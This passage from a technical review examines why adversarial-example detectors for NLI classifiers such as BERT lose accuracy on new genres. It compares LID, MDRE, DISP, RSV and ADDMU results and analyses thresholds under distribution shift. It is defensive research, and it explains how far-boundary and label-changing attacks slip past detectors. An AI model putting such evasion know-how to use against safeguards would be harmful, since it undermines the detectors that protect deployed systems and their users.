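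A mismatch between the fitting set and the test set can make a detector worse than chance. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues used a detector based on the victim's uncertainty, measured by how much its answer varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. They fitted the detector to a one-step attack on images and tested it on a 50-step attack. The AUROC was 0.027, so the detector ranked nearly every attacked image as less suspicious than an ordinary one. They attribute this to the longer attack pushing images so far past the boundary between classes that the victim becomes unusually certain. When they fitted the detector to the 50-step attack, the AUROC was 0.973. The uncertainty scores therefore separated attacked images from ordinary ones well, but fitting to the one-step attack had reversed the ranking.

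The MultiNLI experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why the reference, fitting and test sets need separate names. They trained BERT on 314,162 pairs from the five training genres, and MDRE looks for neighbours among training examples. They then attacked the corpus's test pairs, which came from the five mismatched genres, combined the originals with the altered versions, and used 80% of the result as the fitting set and 20% as the test set. MDRE's logistic regression therefore learned its weights and cut-off from the same genres it was tested on, and only the reference set came from different genres. For LID even this difference is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues do not say which sample supplies the neighbours.

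Regardless of genre, their test set also differs from a realistic stream because it leaves out the 18% of benign pairs that BERT gets wrong. They attacked only the 8,062 pairs, out of 9,832, that BERT had answered correctly, and kept an original only if the attack on it succeeded. MDRE would compare the pairs that BERT gets wrong with the wrong class.

### Changes in texts, attacks, models and proportions

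*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y|x), the rule connecting inputs to labels, stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines prior probability shift as a change in the distribution of labels, p(y), while p(x|y) stays the same.

These terms are easy to misapply here because the victim and the detector predict different labels. A new genre is roughly a covariate shift for the victim, since letters differ from travel guides but "entails" means the same in both. The detector labels inputs "adversarial" or "benign" based on a score. The same score may be strong evidence of an attack in a travel guide but weak evidence in a letter, so a new genre can change how the detector's scores relate to its labels even when the victim's labels keep their meaning.

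Benign inputs can change in source or quality, for example when a service starts to receive text full of typing errors. The detector's scores on adversarial inputs will usually change too, because an attacker starts from the same kind of text.

If only the attacks change, the detector's scores on benign inputs stay the same, so at a fixed threshold the FPR is unchanged and only the TPR moves. Attacks can change in how long the attacker continues, which Lu and colleagues varied by setting the confidence margin by which an attacked image had to fool the victim. On a standard collection of small photographs, LID detected 89% of one attack's images with no margin but only 43% with a margin of 20, even though the detector was refitted for each margin. Fitting it on all margins together lowered detection of the no-margin images from 89% to 45%, so a more varied fitting set does not always help.

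Changing the victim model changes every text's vector, even when the text stays the same. It also changes which texts are adversarial. Liu and colleagues trained a second BERT that differed from their original victim only in its random seed and, as a result, the order of its training examples. The original victim classified none of the altered texts correctly. The second BERT correctly classified 69% of the word-level MultiNLI attacks, 48% of the character-level ones and 28% of the phrase-level ones. Most of the word-level attacks therefore worked on the original victim but not on the second BERT, although Liu and colleagues call the increase in accuracy slight.

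Finally, the share of attacks in the stream can change while the distribution of scores for each kind of input stays the same, which is called prior probability shift. TPR and FPR are unaffected, and so is AUROC, as *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) notes. But the detector's probabilities become wrong. A logistic regression fitted on equal numbers of benign and adversarial inputs is calibrated for a stream in which half of all inputs are attacks. If the true share is 1%, correcting its odds with Bayes' theorem multiplies them by 0.01/0.99, so a reported probability of 50% becomes 1%.

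### Background shift and semantic shift

A change of genre affects some features that matter for the label and many that do not. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, separate the two. They split the representation φ(x) of an input into semantic features φ_s and background features φ_b, which they assume to be independent of each other:

φ(x) = [φ_s(x); φ_b(x)], where p(φ_b|y) = p(φ_b) but p(φ_s|y) ≠ p(φ_s)

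Background features have the same distribution for every label, while the distribution of semantic features varies with the label. In a review, "movie" and "book" are background and "best" is semantic. Book reviews are a background shift for a classifier trained on film reviews. A customer's request for a meal voucher is a semantic shift for a flight-booking system that has no class for that type of request.

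The two shifts affect different kinds of score. A classifier's confidence is an estimate of p(y|x), and under the assumptions above

p(y|x) ∝ p(φ_s|y) p(y)

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels. A density score estimates p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b), which falls when either kind of feature is unusual. Arora and colleagues tested this prediction by using RoBERTa's confidence and GPT-2's perplexity to tell familiar datasets from unfamiliar ones. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 pairs of datasets with a background shift, while confidence did better in both pairs where the unfamiliar texts belonged to new classes.

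Arora and colleagues wanted to catch unfamiliar text, so they counted sensitivity to background as a strength. In an adversarial-example detector, the same sensitivity causes false alarms on harmless text. Distance-based detectors share this sensitivity with density scores because they use the whole vector and don't remove background features. A victim model fine-tuned for inference could in principle discard genre information, so how much remains in its vectors has to be measured. Arora and colleagues suspect that larger classifiers keep some background features, since a larger RoBERTa was much better at telling restaurant and business reviews from film reviews.

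MultiNLI's change of genre is mainly a background shift. The matched and mismatched sets have the same three labels in similar proportions. A program that always gives the most common label scores 36.5% on the matched set and 35.6% on the mismatched set. Williams and colleagues found that individual annotators agreed with the official label about 87–90% of the time in both groups of genres. Arora and colleagues classify even the larger change from SNLI, an older inference corpus based on image captions, to MultiNLI as background shift.

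The classification is approximate, and Arora and colleagues say the two shifts often occur together. Their RoBERTa model's accuracy fell 12 points from SNLI to MultiNLI, so some of what it used to choose a label must have changed. Within MultiNLI, the instructions to crowd workers varied slightly by genre. The face-to-face genre shared its instructions with telephone conversations, and the OUP and Verbatim genres shared theirs with three training genres. Letters and the 9/11 report each had instructions that no training genre used, so their hypotheses may differ from the training data for reasons other than the source of the premise.

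### From a shift in scores to a shift in errors

Whatever causes a shift, it changes a detector's errors only by moving scores relative to the threshold τ. Let F_B(τ) be the share of benign scores below τ, F_A(τ) the share of adversarial scores below it, and π the share of inputs that are attacks. Then

FPR = 1 − F_B(τ)

TPR = 1 − F_A(τ)

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Suppose that benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ_B = 0, that adversarial scores follow one with mean μ_A = 2, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The difference between a random adversarial score and a random benign one has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance 2, so

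AUROC = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√2) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92

A threshold of 1.28 gives an FPR of 1 − Φ(1.28), or 10%, and a TPR of 1 − Φ(1.28 − 2), or 76%. The table keeps this threshold and moves the means by 1. The last column assumes that 1% of inputs are attacks.

| Change | μ_B | μ_A | AUROC | FPR | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 10% | 76% | 7.1% |
| All scores rise | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 39% | 96% | 2.4% |
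| All scores fall | −1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1% | 39% | 26% |
| Only benign scores rise | 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 39% | 76% | 1.9% |
| Only adversarial scores fall | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 10% | 39% | 3.8% |

If all scores rise, the detector catches 96 attacks instead of 76 among 10,000 inputs, but its false alarms increase from 990 to about 3,900. A test that counted only caught attacks would show an improvement. A given score also becomes weaker evidence of an attack. With equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, the probability that an input scoring 1.28 is an attack falls from 64% to 19%.

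If all scores fall, the operator sees fewer alarms and higher precision while the detector misses most attacks. Unfamiliar text can lower a score. Arora and colleagues tested perplexity on inference pairs whose two sentences are nearly identical except for an antonym. The AUROC for recognising these pairs as unfamiliar was 0.045, because language models assign high probability to repeated text.

The last two rows have the same AUROC, which shows only that the two distributions have moved closer together, but their errors differ. When benign scores rise, false alarms nearly quadruple and the TPR stays at 76%. When adversarial scores fall, the TPR is roughly halved, with no change in false alarms.

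A new genre can shift the benign and adversarial score distributions by different amounts. RDE's kernel, for example, levels off for very distant texts, so a genre that raises benign scores may add little to adversarial scores that are already high. A test can also produce the pattern in the fourth row by comparing benign text from a new source with attacks on text from the old one.

### Misplaced thresholds and poor rankings

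When all scores rise by 1, raising the threshold from 1.28 to 2.28 restores the original FPR of 10% and TPR of 76%. When only benign scores rise, the new threshold restores the FPR, but the TPR falls to 39%, and no other threshold recovers both rates. In the first case, only the threshold was misplaced. In the second, the detector also ranks adversarial inputs above benign ones less reliably, which a new threshold cannot fix.

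AUROC cannot show that a threshold is misplaced, because any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged, as Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*. A deployed system has to fix its threshold before anyone knows where the new scores will lie. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) also object in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that the usual measures take little account of the threshold, and they propose a measure that penalises poor separation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores.

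A detector can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still flag too many benign inputs after a shift. *USAD* (2026) tests an image detector that compares a batch of incoming images with benign reference images. The test uses clean photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of the same ten kinds of object, and attacked photographs from the original collection. The AUROC was close to 1, and the paper concludes that the main problem was a threshold that did not allow for small, acceptable changes in benign images. With the normal distributions above, for example, if the adversarial mean is 6 and the benign mean rises from 0 to 1, the AUROC stays above 0.999 but the FPR at the old threshold rises from 10% to 39%. *USAD* instead sets the threshold on the shifted benign images, so that the detector flags only 1%, 3% or 5% of batches of those images.

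That remedy requires known benign examples from the new source, and it may not last if the mix of inputs keeps changing. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) found that a single threshold produced quite different false positive rates for different classes of image. The overall rate therefore changed whenever the proportions of the classes changed, even if the images within each class did not. As an invented NLI example, suppose the false positive rate is 4% for entailment, 10% for neutral and 16% for contradiction. The overall rate is 10% when the classes are equally common, but 12.4% when contradictions make up 60% of inputs and the other two classes 20% each. Guarrera and colleagues kept the rate nearly constant by setting a separate threshold for each predicted class.

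A change in the share of attacks also calls for a new threshold, which can make the detector miss most attacks. Suppose an operator wants to flag an input only when it is at least as likely to be an attack as not. With the original score distributions and equal numbers of each kind of input, the right threshold is 1. If only 1% of inputs are attacks, it is about 3.3, and the detector then catches only about 10% of them. The detector ranks inputs as well as before, but its AUROC of 0.92 is too low to catch most attacks under this rule when they are so rare.

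A detector that ranks inputs poorly needs a better score. Developers can add the new genre to the reference set, refit the detector on new attacks, or look for features that respond to attacks but not to genre. Refitting is enough when the features are still informative, as with the uncertainty detector whose ranking was reversed. Refitting did not fix LID's failure on the high-confidence attacks of Lu and colleagues.

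When a test pools several genres, a misplaced threshold can look like poor ranking. Suppose half the inputs come from a familiar genre and half from a new one that raises all scores by 1. The AUROC is 0.92 within each genre but about 0.90 in the pooled data, because some benign texts from the new genre now outscore attacks from the familiar one. A separate threshold for each genre would restore the original error rates in both, although the lower pooled AUROC makes the score itself look worse.

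## New genres: the MultiNLI results and their explanations

Most of what is known about how NLI detectors perform on new genres comes from one set of accuracy figures. Liu and colleagues tested LID, MDRE and three other detectors on film reviews and on the mismatched MultiNLI set. Four of the five did much worse on MultiNLI, which the paper attributes to the mismatch, and the fifth did no better than guessing on either dataset. But Liu and colleagues compared mismatched inference pairs with film reviews and report no run on matched pairs, so their figures alone cannot show that genre was responsible.

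### The experiment

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each dataset as the model to attack, holding back a fifth of the training data for validation. BERT correctly classified 92.9% of the test reviews and 82.0% of the mismatched pairs. They attacked only the texts that BERT had classified correctly and kept only the successful attacks, each with its original text.

| | IMDB film reviews | MultiNLI, mismatched |
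|---|---|---|
| Mean length (words) | 262 | 34 |
| Possible labels | 2 | 3 |
| Victim's training examples | 20,000 | 314,162 |
| Test examples | 25,000 | 9,832 |
| Classified correctly by BERT | 23,226 | 8,062 |
| Successful character-level attacks | 12,299 | 7,028 |
| Successful word-level attacks | 9,627 | 3,240 |
| Successful phrase-level attacks | 6,315 | 4,340 |

The character-level attack succeeded on 87% of the inference pairs but only 53% of the reviews. The phrase-level attack succeeded on 54% of the pairs and 27% of the reviews, and the word-level attack on about 40% of both. The limits on the attacks were also looser for the pairs. The character-level attack could make up to 128 changes to a pair and 256 to a review, which is nearly four changes per word in an average pair but about one per word in an average review.

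Liu and colleagues randomly split the individual texts, both originals and altered versions, 80/20 into fitting and test sets, so an original could be in the fitting set and its altered version in the test set. This probably made little difference, because a logistic regression with only 4 or 12 inputs can hardly memorise texts. The smallest test set, for word-level attacks on MultiNLI, had about 1,300 texts, so an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

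### The results

The last column of the table shows how much of its advantage over chance (50%) each detector kept on MultiNLI. For example, DISP was 39.4 points above chance on character-level attacks on reviews and 25.0 points above on MultiNLI, so it kept 63% of its advantage. The falls were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Attack | Detector | IMDB accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Fall (points) | Advantage kept |
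|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | DISP | 89.4% | 75.0% | 14.4 | 63% |
| Character | LID | 91.4% | 73.3% | 18.1 | 56% |
| Character | MDRE | 91.9% | 70.2% | 21.8 | 48% |
| Word | DISP | 77.1% | 61.4% | 15.8 | 42% |
| Word | FGWS | 79.6% | 61.3% | 18.3 | 38% |
| Word | LID | 84.1% | 58.5% | 25.6 | 25% |
| Word | MDRE | 75.6% | 63.2% | 12.4 | 51% |
| Phrase | LID | 90.9% | 61.5% | 29.5 | 28% |
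| Phrase | MDRE | 95.1% | 68.1% | 27.0 | 40% |

The fifth detector, which used only the probability of the text under a language model, scored between 47% and 50% throughout.

The drops are far too large to be chance, but the ranking of the detectors is unstable. LID was the best detector of word-level attacks on reviews and the worst detector of the same attacks on MultiNLI. Except on character-level attacks on MultiNLI, the better of LID and MDRE always beat the other methods. Liu and colleagues write that both did, but MDRE did worse than DISP and FGWS on word-level attacks on reviews, and LID did worse than them on word-level attacks on MultiNLI.

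Liu and colleagues also tested each of MDRE's four models alone. All four did worse on MultiNLI than on reviews, except XLNet on word-level attacks, where it did slightly better (62.3% against 59.6%). With only BERT's vectors, detection accuracy on character-level attacks fell from 89.4% to 61.0%. RoBERTa classified the original mismatched pairs better than BERT did (86.7% correct against 82.0%), but detection accuracy using its distances fell about as much on phrase-level attacks, from 92.9% to 65.3%. So the model that classified the new genres more accurately did not provide more robust distances.

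Three examples in the paper's appendix show that the detectors fail in different ways. MDRE and FGWS caught the change from "declined" to "dipped", but LID and DISP missed it. FGWS succeeded because "dipped" occurs only 45 times in the training corpus, below its threshold of 92. It missed the change from "store" to "shopping" because "shopping" occurs 1,153 times. In that text it replaced two words the attacker had not changed, "mentioning" with "name" and "buffer" with "pilot".

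In the third example, only LID caught an attack on a rambling, apparently spoken premise about progress in school. Liu and colleagues suggest that MDRE missed it because the ungrammatical premise may have a vector unlike those of normal examples. But an unusual vector should be far from its neighbours, and MDRE is meant to flag such texts, so this seems to be a reason for MDRE to catch the attack. The suggestion works only if MDRE had learned to accept large distances, which could happen if many benign pairs in its fitting set were also far from the training data.

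### What the authors' explanation predicts

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the lower scores. Mismatched test data make the task harder, and LID and MDRE are sensitive to sample distributions, so benign texts whose vectors are distributed differently from the training data, such as noisy texts, will affect the results. Na Liu's 2021 master's thesis, *Detecting adversarial examples of text*, had already described separating attacks from "normal and noise counterparts" as a problem without an effective solution, but the later paper does not test noisy benign text.

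If unfamiliar benign pairs are the problem, the detectors should flag too many of them, but Liu and colleagues report neither the FPR nor the TPR. MDRE's 63% accuracy on word-level attacks could come from an FPR of 37% and a TPR of 63%, which would fit the explanation well. It could also come from an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 36%, which would fit poorly because most of the errors would be missed attacks.

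The design also removes the most obvious way a new genre could lower a detector's accuracy, because Liu and colleagues fitted the logistic regressions on the same mismatched genres they used to test them. In the earlier invented example, MDRE halves the sum of four distances and subtracts 6. If every distance in the new genres were larger by 2, a regression fitted on those genres would subtract 10 instead, and its accuracy would be unchanged. A uniform shift could have lowered accuracy only if the fitting examples had come from familiar genres.

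The five mismatched genres might still shift the distances by different amounts, so that no single constant suits all of them. A rough calculation shows how different they would have to be. Suppose that, within each genre, MDRE could separate phrase-level attacks as well as it did on film reviews. With normal distributions of equal spread, 95% accuracy means that the average adversarial score is d = 3.3 standard deviations above the average benign one. If the genres' averages themselves vary with a standard deviation of s, measured in units of the spread within a genre, the best single threshold is correct in about

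Φ(d / (2√(1 + s²)))

of cases. To bring this down to the observed 68%, s must be about 3.4. The genres would have to differ from one another several times as much as texts within a genre do. That is possible, since nobody has published the distances, but it is a lot to assume.

It is not even certain that LID's neighbours came from other genres. The instructions in the code repository, *MDRE* by NaLiuAnna, explain how to run the LID detector but not where its neighbours come from. *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples* (Tonni and Dras, 2023), a later paper with one author in common, uses the same implementation and describes the neighbours as training examples, which is probably right. If they came from the test data instead, LID's reference set would have had the same genres as its inputs, and its falls of 18 to 30 points would not be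 due to new genres.

### Detectors that compare nothing with a reference set

DISP and FGWS use no distances to reference examples, yet they lost 14 to 18 points. If sensitivity to vector distributions were the main problem, LID and MDRE should have lost clearly more. On character-level attacks, they did lose about 4 to 7 points more than DISP. On word-level attacks, LID lost more than either DISP or FGWS, but MDRE lost less than both.

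This comparison is imperfect because a change of genre can also hurt DISP and FGWS. FGWS, for example, uses word counts from the training corpus. The scoring rule described earlier may also understate DISP's success on MultiNLI, which has three labels. Finding altered tokens does not seem to be DISP's problem, since the component that does this had an F1 score of 0.95 on reviews and 0.98 on MultiNLI for attacks of DISP's own kind.

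Tonni and Dras tested more detectors on the same two datasets, again using only the mismatched pairs. One of them, Randomized Substitution and Vote (RSV), is especially informative because it uses neither a reference set nor a classifier fitted to distances. RSV makes many versions of the text by replacing random words with synonyms, runs the victim model on each version, and flags the text if the majority prediction differs from the prediction for the original input.

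| Detector | IMDB, character | IMDB, word | MultiNLI, character | MultiNLI, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 81.4% | 67.5% | 70.4% | 58.4% |
| MDRE | 84.6% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.7% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Nearest neighbours and influence | 100% | 89.9% | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| Word contributions (SHAP) | 81.2% | 76.4% | 61.4% | 69.7% |
| FGWS | – | 75.5% | – | 61.1% |
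| RSV | – | 88.8% | – | 60.5% |

RSV lost 28 points on word-level attacks, more than any other detector in the table. The likely reason is that a single synonym can change the correct answer for an inference pair, which makes the vote unreliable even for benign text. Tonni and Dras used similar settings for both datasets and note that other settings might suit MultiNLI better, so some of the loss may be avoidable.

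The strongest method overall combines nearest neighbours with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the victim's loss on a given input. It assumes that the most influential training examples for an ordinary input are also close to it, but that those for an attacked input are not. For each input, the detector selects the 500 most helpful and 500 most harmful of 6,000 sampled training examples. A logistic regression then classifies the input using their distances from it and their ranks among its nearest neighbours.

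Tonni and Dras also tested, on 1,000 originals and their altered versions, whether a simple classifier could separate the training examples nearest to the original from those nearest to the altered version. With the data reduced to two dimensions, the classifier was correct about 56% of the time for both datasets and both attacks, so the choice of neighbours was no less informative on mismatched MultiNLI than on reviews. This is weak evidence against a genre effect, because 56% is close to guessing and the test did not measure how far away the neighbours were. The most influential examples were easier to separate on reviews (69% and 78%) than on MultiNLI (64% and 56%).

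Tonni and Dras conclude that detection is "innately harder" on MultiNLI because it has three classes and mismatched test sentences. They varied neither factor, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Film reviews as a comparison

The size of the loss on MultiNLI also depends on the accuracy on film reviews, which varied between experiments. For word-level attacks, LID scored 84.1% on reviews in the original experiment but 67.5% in the later one, while its MultiNLI scores were almost identical, at 58.5% and 58.4%. Its apparent loss therefore fell from 26 points to 9. For MDRE, the loss fell from 12 points to 8 on word-level attacks and from 22 to 16 on character-level ones.

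Tonni and Dras limited each detector to about 5,000 originals and 5,000 altered texts, and they attribute the lower MDRE scores to these smaller fitting sets. The limit had no effect on the MultiNLI word-level data, which has only 3,240 pairs, so it would explain why those scores barely changed. But LID's regression has only 12 weights and a constant, so cutting its fitting set from about 15,400 texts to 8,000 should not lower its score by 17 points. Some other difference between the two runs probably contributed. The baseline changed by more than half the size of the effect it was meant to measure.

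The texts also differ in length. Li and colleagues ran the genetic word-level attack that Liu and colleagues later adapted. It changed 4.9% of the words in film reviews averaging 215 words, or about ten per review. On MultiNLI, where it altered only the hypothesis, it changed about two words. Ten changes give a detector such as FGWS or DISP many more chances to detect a changed word. The effect on distance-based detectors is less clear, because changing ten words in a long review may move its vector no further than changing two words in a short pair.

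### Inference pairs without a change of genre

A dataset whose training and test inference pairs come from the same source would better test how hard the task itself is. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) used one such dataset, SNLI, whose premises are image captions. They compared it with two review datasets and a collection of news articles, and included a new detector that relies on the victim model's uncertainty.

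ADDMU, short for adversary detection with data and model uncertainty, computes two numbers. For model uncertainty, it classifies the same text several times while switching off random parts of the network. If p_ij is the probability of class i on pass j, p̄_i its average over the N_m passes and C the number of classes, then

MU(x) = (1/C) Σ_i (1/N_m) Σ_j (p_ij − p̄_i)²

For data uncertainty, ADDMU leaves the network alone and hides random words. With x_1, …, x_N the resulting versions and y the victim's original prediction,

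DU(x) = (1/N) Σ_i (1 − p_y(x_i))

ADDMU then computes q_m, the share of ordinary training texts with at least as much model uncertainty as the input, and q_d, the same share for data uncertainty. It ranks inputs by the product q_m·q_d, and a small product indicates an attack. For instance, if 5% of training texts have at least as much model uncertainty and 10% have at least as much data uncertainty, the product is 0.005. By Fisher's method for combining independent tests, an ordinary text has about a 3% chance of a product that small. That figure is approximate because the two uncertainties are unlikely to be independent, but the ranking does not depend on it.

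Unfamiliar text is still a problem for ADDMU. If the victim model is less certain about a new genre, benign texts from that genre would have small values of q_m and q_d, and ADDMU would flag more of them.

Yin and colleagues developed ADDMU because of a weakness in how researchers test detectors. Most attacks stop as soon as the victim model's prediction changes, which leaves the altered text close to the boundary between two classes. A detector can then do well just by flagging texts that the victim model classifies with low confidence. In most of their tests with ordinary attacks, the victim model's highest class probability was a better detector than RDE, the density method described earlier.

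They therefore created far-boundary examples by continuing the attack until the victim model assigned its wrong answer a probability of at least ε. They set ε at 0.9 for reviews and news and 0.7 for SNLI. In one news example, replacing only "company" with "firm" changed the answer, with 63% confidence in the wrong class. The far-boundary attack changed three other words and reached 95%. On single-sentence film reviews, people rated the two kinds of attack almost equally for preserving meaning, at 3.96 and 3.90 out of 5.

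On those reviews, the far-boundary version of TextFooler reduced RDE's TPR from 62.9% to 31.9% at an FPR of 10%. RDE was still well above chance, with an AUROC of 0.815 and an F1 score of 45, compared with about 17 for a random detector that flags 10% of benign texts. Yin and colleagues call the result worse than random guessing because they compare it with a random detector that has an F1 score of 50, but that detector flags half of all benign texts. RDE did no better than chance when the victim was an older recurrent network, where its F1 score was 15.6.

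The table compares AUROC for the ordinary TextFooler attack. DIST is a nearest-neighbour detector that Yin and colleagues built as a baseline. It measures how much further a text lies from the training examples of its predicted class than from those of the closest other class. They used DIST instead of LID, which they say does not work well against attacks on text.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Mean length (words) | RDE | DIST | ADDMU |
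|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 19.2 | 0.865 | 0.879 | 0.888 |
| Yelp | Sentiment of business reviews | 2 | 152.8 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.916 |
| AG News | Topic of news articles | 4 | 35.5 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.986 |
| SNLI | Inference | 3 | 8.3 | 0.810 | 0.745 | 0.897 |

RDE and DIST did worst on SNLI even though its test data match its training data. Neither the number of labels nor the length of the texts explains the differences on its own. AG News has the most labels and the highest scores, which counts against Tonni and Dras's view that three classes make detection harder. Its scores are also higher than Yelp's even though its texts are much shorter. SNLI does have the shortest texts, however, and the attacks changed only the hypothesis.

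The AG News results also give reason to be cautious about explanations based on the source of the data. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) reports lower detection on AG News for a different detector, trained together with the victim model, and attributes this to the absence of news from BERT's pre-training corpus. But Yin and colleagues also used BERT, and AG News was their easiest dataset. An unfamiliar source is a plausible reason for a low score on almost any dataset, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

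ADDMU did about as well on SNLI as on SST-2, so inference is not equally hard for every detector. The next table shows that it also did much better than RDE on SNLI at a fixed FPR of 10%. The last two attacks in the table are character-level.

| Attack on SNLI | RDE, AUROC | RDE, TPR | ADDMU, AUROC | ADDMU, TPR | ADDMU, TPR on far-boundary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.810 | 46% | 0.897 | 69% | 54% |
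| BAE | 0.768 | 42% | 0.810 | 48% | 35% |
| Random typos | 0.765 | 35% | 0.860 | 56% | 45% |
| TextBugger | 0.830 | 52% | 0.906 | 69% | 51% |

Most of ADDMU's success on SNLI came from model uncertainty. Against the far-boundary version of TextFooler, model uncertainty alone had a TPR of 60%, but data uncertainty had only 32%, which lowered the full method's TPR to 54%. Yin and colleagues suggest that inference needs a more sophisticated way of generating similar texts than masking random words, which fits RSV's poor result on MultiNLI.

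Scores may also be low because BERT is less confident about ordinary pairs, which makes low confidence weaker evidence of an attack. Yin and colleagues chose ε so that average confidence would be about the same on attacked and ordinary texts, and SNLI needed a lower value than the other datasets, so BERT was probably less confident about ordinary SNLI pairs. The same may be true of MultiNLI, where BERT makes more mistakes than on SNLI.

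### How much the task alone might explain

The SNLI results allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy a detector would lose moving from reviews to inference without a change of genre. If benign and adversarial scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of A corresponds to a best accuracy of Φ(Φ⁻¹(A)/√2) on a balanced test set. Yelp is the closest match to IMDB because both consist of long reviews. Both teams also used the same kind of typo attack, but implemented it differently.

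| Detector | Comparison | Word-level attack | Character-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIST | Yelp to SNLI (estimated) | 15 points | 19 points |
| RDE | Yelp to SNLI (estimated) | 8 points | 10 points |
| MDRE | IMDB to mismatched MultiNLI (measured) | 12 points | 22 points |
| LID | IMDB to mismatched MultiNLI (measured) | 26 points | 18 points |

DIST, which like MDRE uses distances to neighbours in particular classes, loses about as much without a change of genre as MDRE did with one, so this comparison leaves almost none of MDRE's loss for genre to explain. Comparing MDRE with RDE instead leaves 4 points unexplained for word-level attacks and 12 for character-level ones. These estimates are rough because they combine different detectors, attacks and datasets, but they show that distance-based detectors normally do much worse on inference than on reviews.

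### Attacks that change the correct answer

Yin and colleagues suspected that some attacks are hard to detect because they change the correct label. The attacked text then fits in with the training examples of its new class, so a detector is less likely to flag it. To test this, they asked crowd workers to relabel attacked reviews from SST-2 and Yelp, and compared the texts ADDMU caught with those it missed.

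| Dataset and attack | Label changed, among caught texts | Label changed, among missed texts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 13% | 36% |
| SST-2, BAE | 14% | 60% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21% | 41% |
| Yelp, BAE | 23% | 43% |

In one missed example, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", which makes a positive review negative. If the relabelled texts are representative, removing all texts with changed labels would raise ADDMU's TPR on SST-2 from 46% to about 65% against BAE and from 67% to 74% against TextFooler. The difference between the two attacks would shrink by more than half.

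The relabelling covered only sentiment. Changed labels are probably more common in inference, where the *BERT-ATTACK* results described earlier show that annotators agreed with the original labels much less often after an attack. Suppose that a share c of the altered pairs has a changed label and looks just like benign text to the detector, and that nothing else distinguishes MultiNLI from reviews. The detector's advantage over guessing is then multiplied by 1 − c. For changed labels alone to explain the MultiNLI results, c would have to equal the share of the advantage that was lost. For MDRE, this means that labels would have to change in 49% of word-level attacks, 60% of phrase-level attacks and 52% of character-level attacks.

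Half is high but possible for word-level attacks. It isn't credible for typos, which can make a sentence hard to read but rarely turn an entailment into a contradiction. Changed labels may explain much of the loss on word-level attacks, but the loss on character-level attacks needs another explanation.

### The two MultiNLI sets under attack

Several teams have attacked BERT on both the matched and the mismatched set. Li and colleagues found that before the attack, it correctly classified 85.1% of matched pairs and 82.1% of mismatched pairs. With 1,000 pairs in each sample, this 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 3 points.

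The attacks also worked almost equally well on both sets. When *BERT-ATTACK* altered the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy fell to 7.9% on matched pairs and 7.0% on mismatched ones, and the attack changed a similar share of the words in each set. When it altered the premise, accuracy fell to 11.9% on matched pairs and 13.7% on mismatched ones. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, reduced BERT's accuracy to 0.9% on the matched set and 0.8% on the mismatched set. A detector would therefore face attacks of similar strength on both sets.

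This makes a large genre effect less likely but does not rule it out. A victim can give the same answer to two texts whose vectors are far apart, so distances could change a lot even if accuracy changes little. The victim's additional mistakes on mismatched pairs cannot have affected the detectors, because Liu and colleagues left out every pair that BERT got wrong.

### The case for a genre effect

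Liu and colleagues' explanation may still be partly right. MDRE searched for neighbours in genres other than those of its test pairs, which could have reduced its accuracy in a way that fitting on the new genres would not fix. If a benign pair lies at distance D from its nearest training example, and an attack moves its vector by δ at a right angle to the line between them, the new distance is √(D² + δ²). When D and δ are both 1, the attack raises the distance from 1 to 1.41. If the genre is unfamiliar and D is 3, the same attack raises it only from 3 to 3.16, an increase that ordinary variation among benign pairs can easily hide.

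The character-level results fit this account best, because changed labels cannot explain them and MDRE lost 22 points while DISP lost 14. The weak performance of DISP and FGWS does not refute the account, because a new genre may have hurt them by introducing unfamiliar words. Fitting the detectors on mismatched pairs probably made the genre effect smaller than it would be in practice. If an operator fitted MDRE on travel guides and government reports and then received fundraising letters, the distances would shift uniformly, and the fitting removed that shift here.

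No published study appears to have run the same detector on both MultiNLI sets. Tonni and Dras repeated the experiment on the mismatched set only, and the papers that used both sets tested attacks, not detectors. Running the detectors on the matched set would require no new data, since the set is public and the same attacks work on it. Until someone does this, the 12 to 30 points that LID and MDRE lost reflect the overall difference between film reviews and mismatched inference pairs, and the share due to genre is unknown and could be anywhere from zero to substantial.

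## Noisy but harmless text

Suppose someone typing in a hurry writes "decilned" for "declined", and the victim model changes its answer from contradiction to entailment. The writer meant no harm, but an attacker's program could have produced the same text. A detector should flag this text if its purpose is to prevent wrong answers, since the service can then ask the writer to check the spelling, but not if its purpose is to identify attackers whose accounts should be blocked.

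A detector can target inputs that someone wrote to fool the model, inputs unlike the training data, or inputs that the model will probably get wrong. These often coincide, but not always.

| Input | Meant to fool the model | Unlike the training data | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
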